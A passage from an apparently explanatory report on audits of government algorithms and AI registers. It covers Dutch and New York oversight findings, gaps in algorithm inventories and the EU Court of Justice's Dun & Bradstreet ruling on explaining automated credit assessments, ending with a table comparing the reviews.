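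The government kept all six failing algorithms in use while the bodies worked on the problems. The responsible minister had asked internal experts whether this was safe, and accepted their assurances. Several bodies disputed the findings, and the Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying. The Court has continued to examine three algorithms a year, according to a letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

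The Court also helped write *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, joint guidance from the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. It is a handbook of risks and suggested tests for public auditors, so it has no results to compare with these.

### Registers with missing entries

The UK's count of published records is hard to interpret without a list of the tools in use. The Netherlands Court of Audit collected this information for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) by asking 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They reported 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

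The organisations counted their own systems, so the true total could be higher. But 167 of the systems were still experimental, and a reader might not expect a public register to list them all. Even with these excluded, the register would have covered at most about 8%. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet conceded that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

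In April 2025, New York State Comptroller DiNapoli's office reported similar gaps at four state agencies that used AI for purposes such as monitoring prisoners and detecting licence fraud. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* quotes his complaint that there was "no inventory".

New York City has an annual list of algorithmic tools, but an August 2026 audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its March list contained a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). That could mean that agencies had become more open or that they had bought more software. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office had already found in 2023 that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023).

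### A credit score in court

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a refusal much like the loan applicant's. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that assessment.

The judges ruled that under the GDPR, the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

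This is a demanding form of explainability. In the terms of ISO/IEC TS 6254, the customer is entitled to a rationale, not just a justification. A refusal letter that cited the applicant's debts when her short credit history had mattered more would probably not meet this requirement. The judgment establishes what such companies must provide to people, but it doesn't show how many of them do so.

### How the cases differ

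| Review | What it tested | Reviewers' access | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Public information about a company and its model | Public documents and company reports | Some companies disclosed more |
| Wright and colleagues, 2024 | Published bias audits and notices to candidates | Employers' public web pages | The Comptroller still found weak enforcement in 2025 |
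| State Comptroller, 2025 | Enforcement of those disclosure duties | The department's enforcement work and a review of 32 companies | The department accepted most recommendations |
| Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022 | Explainable models and accountable procedures, among other safeguards | Documents, staff and models | All six failing algorithms stayed in use during repairs |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024 | Entries in a public register | Organisations' own lists | The cabinet conceded that registration was insufficient |
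| Court of Justice, 2025 | An explanation of one person's credit assessment | Questions referred by an Austrian court | National courts across the EU must follow the ruling |

Missing information was hardest to interpret for reviewers who relied on public sources. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell an exempt employer from one that was breaking the law, and Wan and colleagues couldn't award points for facts that a company didn't disclose. The Dutch auditors could ask the passport agency directly, and learned that it had no explanation of its software, rather than one it was withholding.
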